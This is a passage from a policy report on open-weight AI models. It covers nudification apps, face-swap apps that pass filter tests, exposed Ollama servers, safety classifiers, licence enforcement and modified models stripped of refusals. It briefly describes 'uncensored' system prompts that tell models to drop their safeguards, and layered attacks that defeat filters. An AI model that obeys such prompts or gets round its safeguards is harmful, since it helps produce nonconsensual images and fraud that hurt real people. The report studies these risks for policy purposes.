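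Some of the 4chan users also relied on companies. Grok accounted for 13% of all mentions of models and Stable Diffusion for another 12%. Stable Diffusion can run on a user's own computer, and once people have the files, a payment firm or app store can't stop them from making images. But they first need a site that shares the files, and the 4chan users exchanged them through model hubs and temporary file-sharing services.

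The two datasets do not show which group is larger. The researchers chose the communities because people there discuss these images, and someone who buys an app has no need to discuss it. Other evidence suggests that most people who make these images use a company's service. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts over 200 services, built on openly available models, that let people without technical skill make such an image within minutes. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that generation typically runs on cloud services rather than on the user's own machine.

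### The companies that the apps depend on

An operator that sells fake nudes will not filter them out, so any obstacles to these apps would have to come from companies further up the supply chain. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular, easy-to-find nudification websites. Most were explicitly aimed at undressing women. The sites' payment methods included credit cards and cryptocurrency.

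*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) adds cloud computing, web addresses and login services to the list of things such apps need from other firms, and cites an estimate that the apps take in more than $36 million. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. They noted that some sellers displayed the companies' logos on their pages, and urged the companies to look for and remove such sellers.

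Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all 35,000 such models that its researchers had studied, according to its *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. The ban did not need the uploaders' agreement, because the payment firms had leverage over Civitai and Civitai controlled the pages. Users then put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, so the ban did not remove them from the internet.

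One of the paid apps was the one Reddit posters mentioned most until October 2025, when the company gave itself the right to end its rewards programme and take back credits. Mentions then dropped sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues think this suggests that providers can curb promotion, although they also saw some users move to other apps. They could not tell whether people made fewer images. The company may have acted only to save money, but the result suggests that much of the promotion depended on a reward that a company could withdraw.

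App stores distribute tools that can make fake nude images without advertising it. Daffalla and colleagues found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores and tested the 155 that would put a face from one uploaded picture onto a body from another. They used four pairs of AI-generated faces and nude bodies, covering men and women with light and dark skin. All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%), while 30 apps refused every swap. The other 16 refused only some, and their filters failed most often on a picture of a dark-skinned person.

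None of the 155 apps mentioned undressing people in its store description, so a store that looks only for apps that advertise it would miss all of them. Daffalla and colleagues found terms of service for 106 of the apps. Of these, 38 required the consent of the people in the pictures, but those apps were no more likely to have a working filter.

However, the tests succeeded on all four pairs in 80% of the iPhone apps and 59% of the Android apps, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Google requires apps with generative AI to prevent the creation of content that its rules restrict, while Apple has no specific rule about this. Daffalla and colleagues offer Google's rule as one possible explanation. The stores also list different apps from different developers, which could account for some of the gap. Google's rule may have helped, but more than half of the Android apps still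 broke it.

Outside parties could stop most of these apps. Of the 98 whose privacy policies said where they process faces, 81 did so on remote servers, where the developer handles every request and could filter it. Of the 109 apps that allowed everything, 61 required payment to use the face swap. App stores could also periodically test a sample of such apps, as Daffalla and colleagues recommend. National laws have less reach, since only 3 of the 70 Android apps came from developers based in the United States.

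### Whether closing these routes lowers the total

These studies support the first part of the view well. Many people who want a sexual image of someone they know seem to depend on a demo, an app or a paid site, and each of those depends on companies that could refuse to serve it. There is much weaker evidence that fewer images would be made if those companies refused.

AI Forensics' decoy demos came close to testing this, because they turned away everyone who used them. The researchers had good reasons not to collect identifying data, but this meant they could not see what people did after the error message. Some may have given up, while others may have opened the next demo on the list, which would have been easy because seven of the nine leading models would comply. Following people after a refusal, or counting images before and after a large site closes, would give a better estimate of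 *d*.

The proportion of companies that refuse is also a poor measure of how many misusers they stop. If nine of ten equally convenient sites start refusing and the tenth is easy to find, the tenth can serve nearly everyone. Medeiros and colleagues therefore think that action at a single point will probably fall short, and they want hubs, payment firms and forums to tighten their rules together. They still see an opportunity in the concentration of payment processing, model hosting and file sharing in a few companies, because regulators can reach those companies.

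It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other kinds of misuse. One request can produce a finished fake nude, and many people want one. They can judge the result at a glance, and a filter that compares faces can check it too. But a request for help with a cyberattack can look exactly like a request from someone defending against one, as Hugging Face's staff found when closed models refused to read their attack log.

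When each misuser hurts one or a few people, stopping 30% of them spares roughly 30% of the victims. That would not hold for biological weapons, because a few people could do most of the harm, and they might also be the most willing to look for a way around the obstacles.

Small obstacles could conceivably work better against some complex crimes. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, and an unskilled person who needs a hosted model's help with each gives the host many chances to notice and refuse. This is a conjecture about unskilled people, and the studies of fake nudes cannot test it because the people in them needed only one answer.

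## The view that the rules are meant for legitimate companies

People who see these rules as meant for legitimate companies agree that a licence or an optional filter constrains only those who choose to comply, but they don't consider this an objection to the rules. They think much of the harm from open-weight models comes from companies and hobbyists who deploy a model without knowing what it will do, and who would follow a clear rule if they had one.

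*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes intentional misuse from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. It calls for product-safety rules that address both, and adds that misuse may need public-safety measures such as security protocols at biology laboratories. Anyone who accepts this distinction will not judge an acceptable use policy by whether it stopped the Chinese military.

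Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts may therefore unintentionally end up with one that refuses less than the original. The firm would probably test the model again if the developer told it to in the documentation, but a criminal who wants to remove the refusals would learn little from the same documentation.

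### What each lever does for a willing company

A company's lawyers can learn from a licence's acceptable use policy which uses the developer considers unsafe or unacceptable. The policy also lets the developer disown a use, as Meta did with the Chinese military's work with Llama.

Contracts can also settle who pays when something goes wrong. For example, the clause on third-party claims in the first Apertus policy puts the cost on whoever chose how to use the model. Such terms divide the cost between the parties that agreed to them, but they don't decide whom an injured person may sue, because that person never agreed to them.

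Hubs can help by making the developer's guidance easy to find and checking that it is complete. Srikumar and colleagues also consider reviewing each upload beforehand, but warn that this would fit badly with frequent small revisions and might turn the hub from a neutral platform into a publisher. Restrictive licences may also backfire by pushing users from the safest models to ones with fewer conditions.

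### Which party is asked to do what

The division of duties goes back to a workshop on 11 April 2024, when Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub brought together 50 experts from industry, universities and civil society, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. In the resulting report, Srikumar and colleagues describe a value chain, meaning everyone involved in getting a model from its developer to its users. They list 15 measures against harm and name one or more parties who should lead on each.

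| Party | Examples from 2024 | Measures it leads or jointly leads | Some of its duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Meta, Mistral | 12 of 15 | Publish a licence, guidance and safety tools; watch public forums for misuse; take reports of incidents |
| Adapter, who fine-tunes the model | LMSYS, which made Vicuna from Llama | 1 of 15 | Add safety measures suited to the adapted model's purpose |
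| Hosting service, including hubs | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai | 5 of 15 | Moderate the models on its site; act against accounts that break its terms; publish figures on violations |
| App developer | Midjourney | 6 of 15 | Filter for the app's purpose; monitor use; act on reports |

Model developers write many of the rules, but hosting services and app developers, which have user accounts to suspend, take the lead in punishing people who break them. Hubs can do this only in part. They rely on logins for enforcement, so they govern people who upload models better than people who download them.

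In Srikumar and colleagues' example of fake nude images, developers screen the training data, developers and adapters add content filters, hosting services moderate models tailored to such images, and app makers add detection and a way for users to complain. Social networks limit the spread of whatever gets through. They also say that a service that runs models on its own machines should monitor their use directly and enforce its terms. Hugging Face's Spaces is such a service, so under this scheme the company has a duty to check what its demos produce as well as to take down reported pages.

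Partnership on AI repeated the principle that November in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), which says that several parties should share responsibility for open models. Tse and colleagues build on the same list in their 2026 framework. They argue that those who adapt, host or deploy a model each need their own internal governance, because the developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. They also cite China's cybersecurity standards committee, which wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people who download a model about its risks.

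Adapters have more responsibility now than they did in 2024, when they led on a single measure. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. This settles who is responsible for some modified models, but Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for models modified for harmful purposes as an open question. The rules therefore have yet to do one of the jobs this view gives them.

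### Servers that anyone can use

A January 2026 study gives an idea of how common careless deployment is. Researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

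Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. They saw 36% of the servers only once. Another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Just over 48% of servers advertised that their models could call tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software. Strangers could use an open server to write spam or phishing messages while the owner paid for the electricity. If the model could search the owner's files, they could ask it for passwords.

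The researchers could also read some operators' system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they saw these for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, but the prompts for the other three quarters are unknown. SentinelLABS also counted at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" prompts instructing the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could count only prompts they could see.

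Most of these operators were probably careless rather than malicious. A fraudster gains nothing by letting strangers use his server, and a company that wanted to protect its data would not knowingly do it. The uncensored prompts are harder to interpret. Whoever wrote one might be a fraudster, a novelist, a security tester or someone who copied a template without thinking. The published figures cover how operators set up their servers, not what anyone asked the models to do. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but a system prompt alone is not enough to establish that.

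The operators are also hard to identify. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of servers. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home internet connections. The study missed everyone who kept their server private, including competent companies and criminals, so it cannot show what share of all operators are careless.

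Strangers also may not have been able to use every server on the list. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier, smaller scan in which researchers found 10,600 exposed servers and sent each one two questions, such as "What is your purpose?" Only 1,500 answered at least one. But other people are looking for the ones that do answer. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes decoy AI servers that drew 91,403 attack sessions. In one campaign, attackers built a list of targets by sending simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI services.

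This is good evidence that well-meaning people make mistakes that help misusers, but weaker evidence that licences or usage policies would prevent those mistakes. Ollama's default was already safe, and the operators changed it. Some may not have understood what the setting did, and a clear warning next to it might have helped them. Others may have been in a hurry and ignored a warning.

### What a ready-made filter offers

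A companion classifier saves a willing company from building its own filter. Suppose a housing association runs a chatbot for tenants on an open-weight model. The classifier checks each message against a list of forbidden subjects, and if it finds a match, the association's software sends a standard refusal. Meta published Llama Guard for this purpose, and Srikumar and colleagues cite it as an example of the tools a developer can offer.

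Some companies particularly need a filter for harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received (dual-use biology can serve both medicine and weapons). Z.AI can filter requests to its hosted service, but a company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to do its own filtering.

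The same article reports on Shieldstral, a small classifier that the French developer Mistral released in 2026. It checks text and images against rules written in plain language, so the housing association could add a rule against advice on evictions by writing a sentence. Mistral says that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. Size affects cost because the classifier has to run on every message, but Mistral's comparison doesn't show how often the filter is wrong.

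For that, the company needs to know what share of harmful messages the filter catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful messages but also blocks 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocked messages are harmless, even though it classifies 99% of messages correctly. The housing association might accept this, but a security company whose ordinary work looks like an attack could find the filter unusable.

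Filters also fail against skilled opponents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, write that monitoring inputs and outputs can prevent many harms, but that attacks designed to break each layer of safeguards in turn can defeat several layers together. The housing association's tenants are unlikely to design such attacks, so a filter with known error rates would be useful to a company like that even if a determined adversary could beat it.

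### The July 2026 letter

The industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign is mainly about how open-weight models benefit legitimate companies. Microsoft published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is dated 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports an early count of 77 firms. The list has since grown to more than 250 names from most parts of the value chain, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama.

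The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, hospitals and universities use advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose a ban because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because many outside researchers can find flaws and build safeguards. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

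The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They make no commitments of their own, such as publishing a filter with their models, enforcing a usage policy or checking what their customers do.

Dario Amodei, who had already argued that a ban on business use would miss bad actors, agreed with much of this in his reply for Anthropic. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with improper distillation (distillation means training one model on another's outputs).

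He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

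The signatories are slightly more cautious than his summary suggests. They write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. The July attack on Hugging Face offers them some support, because the company's staff investigated it with an open-weight model after closed ones refused. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people make too much of that case. According to The Next Web, he said that hospitals, unlike ransomware crews, cannot change tactics in a week.

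Amodei and the signatories therefore largely agree about well-meaning companies but disagree about attackers. Someone can believe that licences, guidance and filters help a hospital and still think, as Amodei does, that some models need to pass a safety test before anyone publishes them.

### Whether developers can hide behind this view

Critics worry that this view lets a developer publish a policy and a filter, call them safeguards, and blame whoever ignored them when something goes wrong. When Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibilities for later abuse of open models, a Meta spokesperson declined to answer but pointed to the company's protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, though the company later helped write one for open-weight models in general.

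Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, took a stricter view of developers' obligations. She told Reuters that they are not responsible for every misuse but must anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and provide tools and guidance.

Srikumar and colleagues' list is stricter still. It gives developers twelve jobs, and publishing a licence and a filter covers only two of them, which are among those that take the least work. The others include filtering training data, testing for misuse before release and considering a staged release. A company that uses the value chain to argue that safety is mostly other people's work leaves out most of these jobs.

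The claims a developer can make for a filter also depend on which users they cover. A developer that publishes a filter's error rates can truthfully tell a hospital that the filter reduces the risk of harmful answers, but cannot use it as evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because a hostile user will leave it off. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues argue that developers deciding whether to release a model's weights should judge it by the most dangerous capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves with its safeguards in place.

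## Whether companies and hosts keep to the rules

People who hold the three views disagree about misusers, but they all assume that legitimate companies mostly follow the rules. If a host ignores its own policy, nothing stops a casual misuser, and a licence's guidance protects nobody if app makers never read it. A company's most obvious reason to comply is fear of a lawsuit, so it matters whether a developer could win one.

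### What a developer would have to prove

Suppose a marketing firm uses an open-weight model to write fake customer reviews, which the model's licence forbids. To stop the firm in court, the developer needs an enforceable right, which could come from copyright in the weights or from a contract that the firm accepted. The developer must also prove that the firm broke the terms and ask for a remedy that a court can grant. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine these steps under US law and find problems with most of them.

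Copyright would be the better basis because it applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence. Ordinary open-source licences rely on it. Nobody may copy a protected program without permission, and the licence gives permission only to people who keep its conditions, so anyone who copies the program and breaks them infringes the copyright. But this works only if copyright covers what the developer is licensing.

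Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover model weights. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human exercised creative control over it, and in 2023 the Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Training a model looks similar, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights work much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, describes weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions.

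A developer could answer that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. Downloading a model also copies the whole file, which would usually infringe the copyright in a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, while model weights are not translated from any such text.

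Two scholars also consider some less direct copyright claims. A developer could say that its training data is a creative compilation, but most developers gather that data automatically and don't own it. It could argue that the model stores copies of works the developer owns, but authors who are suing AI companies make much the same argument about their books, so few developers would want to help them. Copyright probably protects the short program that runs the model, but users can switch to another program that does the same job. These are the scholars' predictions, and a court might disagree.

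A contract does not depend on copyright, but the user must have agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforces "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted somewhere on a website. The "Agree" button on the Apertus download page is a clickwrap, and the official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion work the same way. The Llama 2 licence sends disputes to California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so Meta's claim that the licence binds people who never clicked looks weak.

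A claim under a valid contract can still fail because of pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. This can happen even when the material has no copyright protection. Courts disagree about how far pre-emption goes. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, has generally let contracts stand. The Second Circuit in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics Genius did not own. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, applied a broad form of pre-emption against the social network X, which had tried to use its terms to stop a company collecting its users' public posts.

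Henderson and Lemley therefore expect terms that forbid users to build competing models to fare worst in court, because those terms come closest to controlling copying. Narrow rules against misuse are more likely to be upheld. A rule against fake reviews, for example, concerns what people do with the text, and a court would have a good policy reason to uphold it. But if other courts adopt Alsup's approach, even rules like this could face strong challenges.

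The developer would still have to find out about the breach, but it can't see prompts on the firm's own computers, and nothing in the reviews identifies the model. It would also have to show what it had lost, even though the victims are misled customers and competing businesses. It might claim damage to its reputation or ask a court to order the firm to stop, but it would have trouble checking that the firm obeyed such an order.

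A developer probably has no better claim against someone who removes a model's refusals. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer, or part of one, without authorisation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms has not been enough on its own, and someone who holds the weights already has the entire model. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who think that bypassing a model's safeguards could sometimes count as unauthorised access, but consider this a stretch.

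As of 2025, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for money or an injunction over their terms. Developers have a reason to hold back, because many trained their models on websites whose terms may forbid it. A court ruling that enforced a developer's terms would also help those websites.

Some legal scholars want the law to restrict the companies' terms further. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

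### Copies that arrive without terms

The developer's position is worse if the marketing firm got the model from a third party's page, because a contract binds only the parties to it and the firm never made one with the developer. Copyright would apply to the firm even without a contract, but Henderson and Lemley think developers have no copyright claim.

A download gate does not automatically carry over when someone re-uploads a model. The uploader of one Apertus 1.5 conversion chose to keep the gate, but Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing. They also show a Hugging Face demo that Stability AI ran for its own Stable Diffusion model, with no terms on the page.

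The developer may have a claim against the uploader. Licences with use restrictions commonly require anyone who passes the model on to include the original terms, so an uploader who accepted the licence and left them out has probably broken it. But the uploader may be a hobbyist with little money, and winning a case against them would not bind anyone who had already downloaded the copy. Sharing the weights is not usually a breach in itself, because open-weight licences permit sharing.

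Licence labels also change as people build on each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, compared the licences of models with those of the models derived from them. When the licence changed, it tended to go from a company's own or otherwise restrictive licence to a permissive one. The clearest starting point was Google's Gemma licence, followed mostly by versions of the Llama and OpenRAIL licences, which also restrict use. The new label probably does not release the uploader from terms they had accepted, but a company that reads only that label will not know about those terms.

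### How many projects carry the terms forward

Behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses, are common in model licences, though only a minority of licences have them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face. More than six in ten had no licence. Of the almost 650,000 with a licence, about 12.1% had behavioural-use clauses and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

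An earlier paper also led by McDuff, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), found behavioural-use clauses in 24.0% of 174,163 licensed repositories in January 2024. On these figures, the share of models with such clauses halved while their number grew from about 42,000 to about 79,000. Some of the fall may be due to how the researchers classified the licences. Another study, using data up to April 2025, put 19.0% of licensed models in a category for machine-learning licences.

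McDuff and colleagues did not measure whether anyone obeys these clauses, and they describe the tools for measuring this as "severely lacking". Software can scan public code for programs that use a restricted model, but it can't easily detect what people do with them. A chatbot that serves insurance customers and one that defrauds them could run on nearly identical code. The researchers suggest public complaint boards, which open-source developers already use, and technical marks that identify a model or its output. They favour these licences and built a free tool for writing them, which makes their admission that nobody can track adherence somewhat more credible.

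In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), the source of the 19.0% figure, Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured whether software projects carry a model's licence forward. They searched GitHub for Python code that named any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models. A program may mention a model only in a comment, so they also checked that the code ran it. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models.

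They then compared the model's licence with the project's in 362,424 links between models and projects, and counted 128,568 conflicts (35.5%). In 109,214 of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one, such as the MIT licence, which requires little more than credit. Only 0.4% of projects that used models with machine-learning licences had a licence of the same type.

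The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on a legal judgement. Jewitt and colleagues also checked the links against two older tables of compatible licences and got conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. They consider the older tables inadequate because they were designed for conventional software, without use restrictions in mind. The disagreement is mostly about one pattern, and leaving out its 109,214 cases lowers their own rate to about 5%.

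They count those cases because machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence. But a project can use a model without containing its weights, for example when the code just names the model and the user's computer fetches it from Hugging Face. It is debatable whether such a project has to repeat the model's terms, and its author may have meant the MIT label to cover only their own code.

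Many of these developers probably chose a permissive licence out of habit. In a preliminary check, 81.5% of projects that used closed models through a paid service also had permissive licences, so developers seem to choose them whatever they build on. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. They attribute developers' choices to convenience, limited knowledge of licensing and perhaps platform defaults.

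This counts against the view that the rules are meant for legitimate companies, because a company that picks up one of these projects may never see the list of forbidden uses. But it does not show that anyone used a model for something forbidden. For example, a homework helper with the wrong label does not break a rule against fraud. The study also covers only public code, and many companies keep their products' code private, so it gives little information about the companies this view is about.

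### Why a firm complies when nobody sues

A firm can have good reason to follow terms that might fail in court. A lawsuit over pre-emption would be slow and expensive, and Henderson and Lemley expect some companies to avoid one even if they would probably win. They have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

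*Unlocking the Weights*, an alert for businesses from the law firm Cooley, calls the licence the "threshold issue" and advises companies to confirm that it permits what they plan to do. It also advises them to look into the licensing history of weights that came through an intermediary, which gives them a good chance of finding terms that an uploader dropped. Cooley warns that companies running a model themselves may have no provider that has promised to cover their losses if the model produces something harmful. They therefore have reason to avoid risky uses even if the developer never checks on them.

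Customers and investors can put similar pressure on companies, but not on a person who generates fake nudes at home. A hospital buying software, or an investor's lawyers, may ask which model the software uses and on what terms.

Caution about breaking the rules can also stop useful work. The Llama 3.2 policy forbade users to remove safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley write that such terms discourage safety researchers while doing little to stop malicious users. Researchers seem to take the terms seriously, although their fear of a lawsuit may be exaggerated.

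Two episodes from 2026 involving Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, show how commercial firms respond to a developer's terms. In March the American company Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2. A developer routed Cursor's traffic through his own computer and found the name of the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor had left this out of its announcement and confirmed it after users asked, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

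In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company used Kimi through a host, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking Moonshot's licence. Cursor named the model only after outsiders had exposed it, so the disclosure is better evidence of the effect of publicity than of the licence.

In July, Moonshot attached a tougher condition to Kimi K3, the model that set off the debate about banning Chinese weights. Companies that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $20 million in any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

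By 27 July, OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to competing hosts, was already offering K3 from seven providers. Under an ordinary open-source licence, hosts could have sold the model without asking anyone, so the clause changed the conduct of any host that signed an agreement. The size of the threshold makes it likely that some did, but the number of providers does not show which ones, and a small host would not have needed to sign. Together AI's *Model Library* advertises Kimi models with reserved computing capacity, but that does not show whether the licence led the company to make a deal.

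The K3 clause is about money rather than misuse. Henderson and Lemley predicted that developers might enforce terms that protect their business long before terms that protect the public. The clause is also much easier to enforce than a ban on fake reviews. Moonshot can see from public listings who sells K3, and the hosts will probably want its next model, but no public listing shows which firms quietly break an acceptable use policy.

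### What hosts do with the power to refuse

A host can enforce its own rules by closing an account, without having to prove copyright or win a lawsuit. This makes hosting policies much easier to enforce than licences, but the host loses a paying customer each time.

Two hosts, Berget AI and CloudSigma, reserve the right to cut off customers, but a clause that allows a host to suspend an account doesn't oblige it to look for breaches. A host that waits for complaints may never hear about the marketing firm, because the people who read the fake reviews don't know which model wrote them or who hosts it.

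Only 3% of the popular image and video demos on Hugging Face checked their output, although the company could have removed the others.

Hubs sometimes remove models, and a licence can give them grounds to do so. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. In the public record of one removal, its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face at first redacted the request, then revealed part of it after journalists reported on the study. Hugging Face said the rightsholder had asked for the removal. The company could cite the licence to take down a page without a court ruling on whether the licence was enforceable.

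In November 2023, Hugging Face's public list contained ten takedown requests from governments and industry. The list was not presented as covering everything Hugging Face removed on its own initiative, so it can't show how strictly the company enforced its rules. Most of the leading developers in Stanford's survey did not disclose how they enforced their policies. Figures on account closures and the reasons for them would help show how strictly companies enforce their rules.

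Outsiders could also test hosts directly by opening accounts, requesting things that the policy forbids but that do little harm in a test, such as fake reviews of invented products, and recording whether anyone intervenes. A small test could mislead, because a host that ignores ten such requests may still notice a customer who sends ten thousand, and a host that blocks all ten may only be filtering for the word "review".

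### The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

Some of these weaknesses disappear when a government forbids a use directly. From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images.

Many licences already contain a similar rule. The licence-writing tool that McDuff and colleagues studied gives every licence a clause against altering a person's appearance or voice without informed consent. A developer who wanted to enforce that clause would face all the difficulties that Henderson and Lemley describe. A regulator enforcing a ban on the system itself should not have to prove that anyone owns the weights or that the operator clicked "Agree". An operator that took its model from a page with no terms should have the same duty as one that took it from the developer.

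Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures and courts deal with harmful uses, and they give sexual images made without consent as an example that the law can and should prohibit. Public authorities have already tried to act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 California sued Sol Ecom and others under the state's unfair-competition law, seeking civil penalties and an order to stop. The complaint described how people had modified open-source models to make these images.

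Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers must include a licence term requiring users to preserve the tool that watermarks a model's output. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, because the developer may be unable to enforce the term against a user who removes the tool. The EU ban puts a duty on the system's operator instead of relying on a private agreement.

The ban gives Hugging Face a stronger reason to check its demos, because it can no longer treat an unfiltered image editor as only a breach of its own policy. It also gives company lawyers a clearer risk to warn their clients about than a licence that may not be enforceable. But regulators still have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. They also need to find the operators and have some power over them, which will be harder with an anonymous website outside Europe than with Hugging Face.

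If AI Forensics' June test of the models behind Hugging Face's leading image editors were repeated after 2 December, it would show whether the most visible demos had become safer. A change would not by itself prove that the ban caused it, because Hugging Face was already under pressure from the US Congress and French officials.

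## Whether a blocked misuser finds a ready-made substitute

A host's refusal achieves little if the person refused can get the same help elsewhere. The first two views disagree about how often that happens, which is the share *d* in the formula *h* × *r* × (1 − *d*). People who think the rules reach only the obedient expect nearly everyone else to find a modified model, meaning a copy of an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has removed. Those who think small obstacles work expect many of the people turned away to give up.

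Modified models could push *d* close to one, because the person who uses one need not be the person who made it.

### Broken once, broken for everyone

This argument is older than large language models. Four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, presented it in 2002 at a workshop on digital rights management, the technology that limits the copying of songs, films and programs, as LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported at the time. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* examines whether such technology could keep files out of the "darknet", meaning every network people use to share copies, including friends passing round discs.

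"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) assumes that some users will get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy, that users will copy a file if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users to each other. A protection system that stops 99 users in 100 can still fail, because the 99 can copy from the one who got through. A writer on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

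Biddle and colleagues use a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", more narrowly, for a protection system in which a method that defeats one copy defeats all the others. Their example is DVD encryption. The code for defeating it spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such code a crime.

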